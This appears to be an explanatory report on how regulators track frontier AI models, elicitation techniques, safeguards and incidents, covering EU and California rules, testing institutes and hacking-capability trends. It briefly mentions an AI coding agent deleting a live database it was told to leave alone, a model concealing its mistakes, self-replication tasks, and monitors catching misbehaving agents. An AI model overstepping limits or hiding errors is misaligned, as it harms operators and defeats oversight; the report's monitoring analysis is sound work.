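# Monitoring emerging AI risks for regulators: tracking new models, elicitation techniques and incidents

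## What a regulator's monitoring service watches, and why it exists

A regulator uses a monitoring service for AI risk to track which advanced AI models exist, what they can do, which new methods draw more ability out of them, which protections work, and what has gone wrong. The service mostly covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. No single inspectorate is responsible for these models because they can do tasks as different as writing software, answering chemistry questions and drafting a letter to the bank. Developers release new models every few months and alter them between releases. Laws change far more slowly, and officials who know only what they knew when they drafted the rules will soon have an outdated understanding of the technology they supervise.

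The European Union buys part of this account from outside. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises those companies. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help with that supervision, under the reference EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032. In the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it split the work into six lots, five for particular kinds of risk and one for testing software. The money, about €9 million, comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025). The exact figure moved a little. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave €9,080,000 when the Commission first announced the tender, while a listing of the July 2025 call, licitatia.ro's *Artificial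 Intelligence Act* (2025), put the estimate at €9,330,000. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, broke the earlier figure down by lot:

| Lot | Subject | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: help with making or using such weapons | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence: help with attacks on computer systems | €2 million |
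| 3 | Loss of control: models that become too autonomous, deceptive or hard to control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people, for instance through persuasive conversation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination or threats to free speech at large scale | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing models that act over many steps | €1.08 million |

The first five lots share a list of tasks. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office and develops risk scenarios and matching thresholds. It builds evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do) that stay private to the Commission, fits existing public ones into the same framework, and writes a standard procedure and reporting template. On request, it runs harder exercises, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or its protections as an adversary would, and uplift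 studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without a model's help. The contractor also supplies "a risk monitoring service in the form of regular briefings on new developments".

The Commission listed models, risk sources, elicitation techniques, mitigation and incidents as examples of such developments. It did not specify an interval or format in the notice, so a quarterly memo and a same-day alert would both satisfy the wording. The quality of the briefings probably depends more on the thresholds from the workshops than on how often the briefings are sent. If the contractor and the office have agreed on what would count as a serious cyber risk, the contractor can judge whether a new model has moved towards it. Without that agreement, the contractor can report little more than the model's release.

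### The five things watched

A model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer sets by training the model on text and other data. It processes and generates text in word-pieces called tokens. The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties for such models to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its class for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

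For monitoring, the terms of a release matter as much as its date. Most leading companies keep their models closed, holding the weights on their own servers and selling access, whereas anybody can download and change an open-weight model. A typical entry in a briefing might be that a laboratory has released an open-weight model as good as the best closed model of a year earlier. This release matters even though the ability is a year old, because no company can now switch it off.

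A risk source is a feature of a model, or of the setting in which people use it, that could cause harm. One example is the ability to find unknown flaws in widely used software. A tendency can also be a risk source. A model that conceals its mistakes from users, for instance, may be dangerous in a hospital even if it is not especially capable.

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. The simplest technique is a better prompt, the instruction that a user types. A tester can also train the model further on the kind of task in question, or give it a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. A model working through a task this way is called an agent. In a hacking exercise, a model without a scaffold writes one answer and stops, whereas an agent runs its attack, reads the error message and tries something else. Each step uses more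 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and so more computing power. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, as distinct from the compute used to train it. Testers usually cap it with a token budget, which limits how much text the agent can read and write before they stop the test. Raising that budget tenfold is itself an elicitation technique, and it is easy for anyone with enough money.

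A mitigation is anything that lowers a risk, including securing the weights against theft or deciding not to release a model. A safeguard is a mitigation built into or around a model to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Examples are a filter that blocks incoming questions about making a virus more contagious, and training that teaches the model to refuse such questions. People keep looking for ways past them, so a briefing has to cover whether the safeguards still work.

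Incidents, in everyday terms, are events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, such as a company's coding agent deleting a live database that its operators had told it to leave alone. The legal definitions are narrower and differ between the EU and California.

These five subjects affect one another, and much of the skill in monitoring is in tracking how. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model in January, and testers find that it cannot complete a network intrusion. In June a researcher publishes a scaffold that breaks the job into steps and retries the ones that fail, and with it the January model succeeds. The weights have not changed, and the January finding was correct for the methods available then, but the model is now more dangerous than the regulator's records indicate. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies or rely on the refusals it trained into the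 model, because anyone who has the weights can train them out. If the developer had kept the weights on its own servers, it could have put a new filter in front of the model within days.

So when a new technique is reported, an analyst should recheck models that the regulator thought it had dealt with. An incident may also be a reason to recheck them, if it is the first sign that somebody has found such a technique and kept quiet about it. A regulator that only kept five separate lists would miss these connections, even if each list was up to date.

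### Regulator, testing institute, contractor

At least two of the winning teams have announced their selection. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the team for the CBRN lot (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors add threat modelling, weapons expertise and evaluation engineering. The work lasts three years, and FAR.AI has promised to brief the Commission "regularly" on the same five subjects. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical lot with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit and others. Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models. The sociotechnical project runs to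 the end of 2028 and includes a monitoring framework "with regular reporting".

These contractors sell expertise and have no regulatory authority. The AI Office is a regulator. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, it can evaluate models, require information and corrective measures from their providers, and impose sanctions. If FAR.AI concludes that a model has become more dangerous, it can report that in a briefing, but only the office can act against the provider.

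The office also does its own monitoring, and the Commission describes the contractors' briefings as a complement to it. The European Commission's recruitment notice *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes technology specialists who track technical and market developments and emerging risks, run evaluations and investigate possible infringements. Operations specialists also prepare briefings, but these cover the office's dealings with the companies it supervises, including missed deadlines. Someone at the office therefore has to combine news of the technology, which comes partly from outside, with news of the companies, which comes from colleagues. A panel of 60 independent experts recruited by the Commission can also alert the office to systemic risks.

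A testing institute sits between the two. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does so for the American one. AISI can find that a safeguard fails, but it is not a regulator and cannot order the developer to fix it. In practice the functions overlap. The AI Office was one of three bodies that ran the tests of agents' hacking ability in a joint exercise of AI safety institutes in 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). AISI also hires contractors. It signed one for cyber and autonomy evaluations in July 2025 after receiving 18 bids, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Under another contract, which Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* lists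 at £348,959, RAND Europe is to develop ways for government departments and regulators to monitor the risks that advanced AI poses to critical infrastructure.

There are so few specialists that governments share them. SecureBio won a contract from CAISI for biological evaluations before it joined the European team (SecureBio, 2026). Sharing spares both sides some duplicate work, but if SecureBio overlooks something, both governments' tests could miss it.

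### The argument for watching, and the objections

The proposal for a standing public monitoring service predates the current generation of models. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose models such a service now has to watch, argued that AI kept surprising governments because they relied on occasional meetings of experts for information, which was too slow. They observed that the field already produces plenty of usable data, in published papers, scores on standard tests and figures for the computing power that projects use. They also noted that the technologies then causing trouble, such as face recognition and synthetic video, had been in research and development for more than a decade, so a government that had followed the research could have prepared.

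Measuring something means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about it, and monitoring means continuing to measure it over time so that changes are visible. For example, a 2019 American government study tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found large differences in performance between demographic groups. This was a one-time audit, but repeating the same tests continuously would also have shown which systems were improving. Comparing several such series of results can reveal trends that no single series shows, for example that AI for attacking computers is advancing faster than AI for defending them.

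Whittlestone and Clark recommended that governments set the objectives for monitoring and control the core infrastructure, such as datasets and search tools, but said they could subcontract parts that need deeper expertise. They predicted that private companies would otherwise fund measurement schemes that suited their own interests. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applied the argument to Britain and found that the government lacked the tools to track AI. It warned that a government relying solely on outside providers would see what commercial interests chose to show it. Its example was OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which omitted the model's size, training compute and training data. The EU's arrangement broadly follows this advice, with private evaluation tools for the Commission and contractors alongside an in-house team.

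One objection is that governments lack the staff. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the AI Act, told a conference in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing experts to better-paying technology companies, according to the Future of Life Institute. He was speaking about national authorities. The AI Office is better off, with more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. It is still a small team to cover the most capable models of every provider on the European market. If the budget allows, the Commission expects to add about 40 enforcement posts in 2027, on initial one-year contracts.

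Contractors can solve part of the problem, provided that the contracts go to people who know the subject. SamuelK, who works in procurement support and has an interest in attracting bidders, complained that EU tenders on AI routinely went to consultants who knew the paperwork but little about AI. However, at least one lot, on CBRN, went to safety researchers and biosecurity specialists. A regulator still needs its own staff who can tell a good briefing from a bad one, because it cannot rely on the firm that writes the briefings to judge them.

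Access is the harder problem. Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments study what an ordinary customer could get, and expressly did not ask for privileged access to companies' systems. That limit was reasonable while developers sold their best models to anyone who paid, but in 2026 it would have left a regulator unable to examine a model at an important moment. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* recounts that ENISA, the agency in question, could not test Anthropic's Mythos model until five months after it was announced, although the model's hacking ability had alarmed officials. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, the wait was about a week. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals have held up better on access, because they included compulsory disclosure by companies and a request that laboratories tell the government when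 they begin a large training run. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to compel access where necessary, but it has to know that a model exists before it can ask for it.

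## Finding out which models exist and what their developers know

A regulator tracks which models exist in a register, a table with a row for each version of every model it has reason to follow. A useful row gives the developer, the date and terms of release, the training compute, the safeguards, and any tests run, with their conditions. It also gives the source of each fact, because a government tester's measurement deserves more trust than the same figure in a press release.

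Each row has to cover a single version because the law can count several versions as one model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, any further training by the original developer belongs to the same model, even after release. A developer can therefore teach a model a new skill in September, and it will legally still be the model released in March. If both versions share a row, the March test results will seem to apply to the September version. Outsiders cannot easily check which versions are available. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to disclose which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

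Regulators have many candidate models to track. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The research group Epoch AI identified at least 201 such models and another 126 possible ones, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Nearly four in ten candidates were therefore uncertain, even though regulators chose the threshold because it is easy to apply. Most candidates will only ever need a brief entry in a regulator's records.

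### Notification and model reports

The EU's strictest duties start at 10^25 operations of training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations. Developers choose N and D before training starts, so they can usually predict whether a model will reach the threshold.

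Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for the systemic-risk class, or after it becomes known that it will. The Commission could therefore be notified months before release, while the model is still being trained. The notification has to show that the model meets the condition, which may take little more than a compute figure. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of the models in this class. It may leave out trade secrets, so its own register should contain more than the public list.

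Notification misses every model below the threshold, unless the Commission finds it some other way and designates it. It can also miss older models, because providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A register built only from notifications could therefore lack models that millions of people use.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The report covers the model's characteristics, how the developer assessed its systemic risks and what it did about them. Signatories must also run the risk process behind the report before a significant update, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The report is probably the most detailed document a regulator gets without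 asking, but the developer writes it and makes the initial judgement about whether an update is significant. The Code is voluntary, and companies that have not signed can show compliance in other ways.

### Asking for information, then for access

When the documents leave a question open, the European Commission can send a formal request. *Article 91* lets it ask for the documentation that providers already have to keep, plus any further information needed to assess whether they comply with the Act. The documentation describes the model's architecture, training process, data and computing resources. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. Providers who give incomplete or misleading answers risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to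 Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026.

If the office asks a developer whether a model is safe, it will get a long, general answer. It would learn more by asking for specific facts, such as a list of every model version the developer's staff were using on 1 September, the cumulative training compute of each, and the largest token budget at which the developer had tested its hacking ability. But to ask such questions, the office must already suspect something and know whom to ask.

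The next step is an evaluation, which the European Commission's *Article 92* allows when the answers to an information request are not enough to assess compliance, or when the AI Office needs to investigate systemic risks from a model in that class. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to request information as the foundation for the office's other powers. This order also makes sense in practice, because testers need to know what they are testing.

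*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the European Commission request a model's weights, source code, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's employees have. Employee access matters because a tester with a customer's account measures the model and its filters together. If the model refuses to help with an attack, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or the safeguard worked. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the tests, as far as confidentiality requires, because the provider could otherwise see the questions and train the next version on them.

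Evaluations are slow, though, and take up the time of the few people who can do them. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Developers hire many of the people qualified for this work, so the rule will probably complicate some appointments.

### California's reports

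California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Two other documents, a public transparency report and a confidential summary of risks from internal use, give a register more information about individual models. Developers must publish the transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. As enacted, the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds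 $500 million.

Regulators anywhere can read these reports for free, but the reports appear only when a model is deployed. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, also points out this limit.

The confidential summaries partly fill that gap. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. No other channel described here routinely covers models that the developer has not released. However, the developer decides how deep the assessment goes and summarises its own work. Three months is also a long time for a model that staff use every day. Because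 the summaries go to California in confidence, regulators in Brussels and London cannot count on seeing them.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026), explains the reasoning behind California's law. Developers hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies develop the ability to check it. That ability is the less developed part of the approach, and the report concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

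### What developers volunteer

AISI and CAISI get early access to models through agreements with developers. In August 2024, for example, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Early access lets a government test models itself while the developer can still act on the results. However, the developer decides which model and version to offer and for how long, and a testing institute cannot compel it to offer more. A public body that is not on the developer's access list can face a long delay, as ENISA did in its five-month wait for Mythos.

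Developers could also share information before they train a model. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training, and to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details that they could not publish. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that these details might include the start and end dates of training, the expected compute and capability, the location and size of the computing cluster, and the names of the evaluators and how long they will have.

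These facts are more useful together because an analyst can check them against each other. Suppose a developer reports running 100,000 chips for 60 days, with each chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is roughly 2 × 10^26 operations. If the developer has declared 10^25, somebody should ask about the difference. The explanation may be innocent, such as several smaller runs on the same cluster.

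Companies may object that this is a burden, or that it reveals release dates and costs to competitors. Belfield argues convincingly against the first objection that a company planning a run of this size already has the information. The second objection is stronger against publishing the information than against giving it to a government in confidence.

Regulators can consult system cards and model repositories for free. A system card is a developer's account of a model's tests and safeguards, usually published on release day. It includes only what the developer chose to disclose. Repositories such as Hugging Face, where people upload and download model weights, often list a model's size, its licence and the model it derives from. A simple script can check them every hour, but entries can be wrong or incomplete, and they do not show copies shared elsewhere.

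### Models without a release

A register based on releases will miss models that developers keep for their own use. These may be the most capable models in existence, and staff may use them with fewer safeguards than customers get.

It is unclear how far EU law covers unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu argues that this creates a structural gap, because most of the provider's duties apply only once a model is on the market, and the models in that summer's agent incidents were still in testing.

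Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, which would narrow the gap. The exemption for purely internal use applies only if the use is not essential to any product or service for others, does not affect people's rights, and does not involve a model with systemic risk. A developer that gives its engineers a coding agent built on a 10^26 FLOP model would fail the last condition. It could reply that the agent is part of its research or, if the engineers are in San Francisco, that the model has never been available in the EU. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

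In the meantime, analysts have to work from indirect signs. A developer may mention an unnamed model in a paper, or finish a large training run and release nothing. Employees may also come forward. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. An entry based on such signs belongs in the register, marked as uncertain.

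Modified open-weight models are easier to see, but there are far too many of them to track. Under the EU AI Act, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of either amount, so the person who does it has no duty to notify regulators.

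The Commission has good reason to set the threshold so high, because a low one would bring the office too many notifications from small firms adapting models for their own customers. The register can group modified versions under the original and give a separate row only to those that change the risk, such as a popular version without refusals or one trained further on virology.

### Capability that comes from use

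The last kind of model that the register misses may be publicly known, and all the recorded facts about its training may be correct. It becomes dangerous because of how much computing power people use to run it.

By the rule of thumb, training a model with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold. Running the model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 10^11 operations per token. An agent that works through ten million tokens uses about 10^18 operations, and a hundred such agents use about 10^20, which is about 0.002% of the training compute.

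Suppose each of a hundred agents has a 3% chance of breaking into a particular network. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. The true figure would be lower, because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, so their attempts are not fully independent. But the attacker needs only one success and can easily recognize it.

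Training compute is useful as a legal test to the extent that it ranks models by what they can do. That ranking becomes less reliable when users can make a model more capable by using more compute to run it. A smaller model run with a lot of compute may outperform a larger one run with little, and when the developer files its notification, nobody knows how much compute the model will be run with. Adding this compute to the training total would change almost nothing, because it is so small by comparison. Lowering the threshold would bring in many harmless models and still not measure the compute used to run them.

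The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", and the Act provides ways to compensate for its flaws. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms. It can also designate a model below the threshold. The Commission recognises that such a model may pose systemic risk through its reach or its scaffolding, and it treats autonomy and tool use as factors that can decide a designation. Yet in February 2026 it gave low priority to further rules on the criteria for designation, according to an internal document reported by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

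The compute threshold is still worth keeping as a reasonable way to decide who has to report. A developer can calculate compute in advance, and an outsider can roughly check it. The European Commission estimates that reaching the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, so the requirement spares small firms. Capability tests take weeks, and their results depend on who runs them. But compute is a poor way to decide which models to worry about, so the register also needs test results, each listed with the token budget used.

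### The case for standing access

All these channels deliver information at particular moments, such as a release, a deadline or a formal request. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a paper for the research organisation GovAI, Wills instead proposes supervising developers continuously, as regulators do with banks. The law would forbid training above a compute threshold unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview staff at any level and sit in on meetings without first opening an investigation. They could also choose how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a release.

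A supervisor who attends a developer's safety meetings would be useful for a register, because they would hear about an internal model when staff start using it. They might also notice a problem that no one in Brussels would have thought to ask about. Wills makes this point about capability gains that are known inside a company but not yet public.

Cost is one objection. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Staffing five AI developers at the same level would take 75 to 100 people, about twice the size of the AI Office's safety unit. A government could afford this, especially if it charged the developers, as bank regulators often do, but finding the people would be hard.

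A supervisor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for spies and criminals. Officials can reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and not taking copies of the model weights.

Closeness to the firm seems the hardest problem to deal with. Supervisors who spend years with one company may come to share its view of the risks, and the company can offer them much higher salaries. Because so much of their work is confidential and discretionary, outsiders would struggle to notice if they became too lenient. Bank regulators rotate staff, make them wait before joining a firm they supervised, and examine the same issue across several firms at once. These measures help, but they also reduce the familiarity that makes supervision worthwhile.

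Wills concludes that the drawbacks of supervision are manageable. That is probably right for the few companies with the most capable internal models, since a regulator would have no other way to observe those models continuously. But supervision does not help with an open-weight model that third parties have modified, because there is no firm to supervise.

### Three models and one test team

Suppose the AI Office has one team free for the next two weeks, and the register has new entries for three hypothetical models.

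| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Availability | Closed; release due in three weeks | Open weights; released eight months ago | Internal use only |
| Training compute | 8 × 10^25, notified | 6 × 10^24, from the developer's paper | About 2 × 10^26, estimated from the size of the cluster |
| Evidence so far | Model Report; tests by AISI | Failed a simulated network intrusion in January | One whistleblower's message and two job adverts |
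| What is new | Slightly better at hacking than its predecessor | A free scaffold, whose author reports that Birch now completes the intrusion | Staff reportedly let it run experiments overnight without approval |

The team should start with Birch. It has the lowest training compute of the three and no notification on file, but anyone can already download both the model and the scaffold, and the team needs no permission to test them. The team can repeat the January exercise with the new scaffold, first at the old token budget and then at ten times that budget, and have a first answer within days. If the claim holds, the office can warn network defenders and consider designating the model.

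Cedar may well be more dangerous, but the team can't test it because they don't have access. The office should send the developer an information request on the same day, which a lawyer can handle without taking up the testers' time. The request should ask when staff began using Cedar, what it can do without approval, and whether any service for European customers depends on it, which affects whether the Act applies.

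Alder can wait a few days. Its developer and AISI have both tested it, and because it is closed, the developer can tighten its filters or withdraw access after release. Someone should still read the Model Report now and check the token budget in the hacking tests. If the developer stopped its agents after a few minutes, Alder should come before the remaining work on Birch, since the release date is fixed. If Cedar's developer confirms the overnight runs and says the model had internet access, the office should ask for access to Cedar at once and move the team to it as soon as access is granted.

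## Following capability over time from test results

Once a register holds test results, an analyst can order them by release date to estimate how fast models are improving. Raw scores are a poor measure of this. If one model solves 60% of a test and its successor solves 80%, the successor is better, but the percentages don't show by how much, because that depends on how hard the extra questions were. Scores also can't rise above 100%, even if models keep improving. For agents, many testers now measure capability by how long a skilled person would take to do the same tasks.

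### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience to complete each task as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without a reliable timing, METR relies mostly on expert estimates. An agent then attempts every task, typically six times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or failure.

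The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and here falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. The formula, from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for p = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

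Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of four hours, but β is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first model's 80% horizon is then one hour, while the second's is only 15 minutes. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may care mainly about the 50% figure, but a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the 80% figure or something stricter. A register should therefore have room for both.

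A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the problem, such as a freelancer on the first day, so somebody who already knew the software would probably be quicker.

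### Doubling times

If horizons grow exponentially, they lie on a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date. The growth rate is usually given as a doubling time d, in the formula H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d), where H0 is the starting horizon and t is the time elapsed. In 14 months, a one-hour horizon grows to about eight hours if the doubling time is 4.7 months, but only to about 3.4 hours if it is eight months.

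The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the period an analyst chooses. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's enlarged test of January 2026, put the recent rate at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It also predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, as developers ran out of room to shift more of their computing budget to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

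### The baseline at the end of 2025

The most useful public starting point for a regulator is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which draws on two years of tests on more than 30 models. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete in half of their attempts was doubling roughly every eight months. It described this doubling time as an upper bound, so the true pace could have been faster. On software tasks that take an expert at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

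Progress in other subjects has to be measured on different scales. In biology, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on open-ended questions written by AISI. By 2025 the best model scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model onto it, the best success rate rose from below 5% in early 2023 to above 60% in summer 2025. AISI did not turn these results into doubling times, and analysts shouldn't either, because a score that can't exceed 100% can't keep doubling.

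AISI did not name the models, so outsiders cannot match its data points to rows in a register. It also warned that it might be underestimating what models could do, because it often could not train them further and did not give them as much test-time compute as possible. AISI had listed no second edition by late November 2026. Its December 2026 trend report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), covers how easily monitors can catch a misbehaving agent, so newer capability figures have to come from separate publications with their own test conditions.

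### Hacking ability in 2026

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives a much shorter doubling time for hacking tasks. In February, the institute estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability.

AISI gave every model the same budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the newest models can do. Changing the budget can change both the scores and the apparent rate of progress.

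Other groups found similar rates. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals for comparison, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 for offensive hacking. This agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of AISI's tasks produced the trend, but the results are not fully independent because all three groups used METR's method and tested many of the same models.

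Two models then scored well above the line. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covered the first, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected organisations. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level tasks, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

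AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, that the earlier version had failed. The two versions therefore need separate rows in a register. The second model above the trend, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's hacking tasks. Reaching eight hours would take 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at the February rate, which gives a forecast of August 2027. Well before then, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its day, so the real error is smaller, but a regulator that had planned around the trend would still have prepared far too late.

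### Did Mythos Preview depart from the trend?

AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the beginning of a faster trend. Sceptics doubted there had been much of a jump, since GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests and its release had caused no catastrophe.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains much of the disagreement. Some comparisons used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so the results could not show any difference between them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found the April version about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

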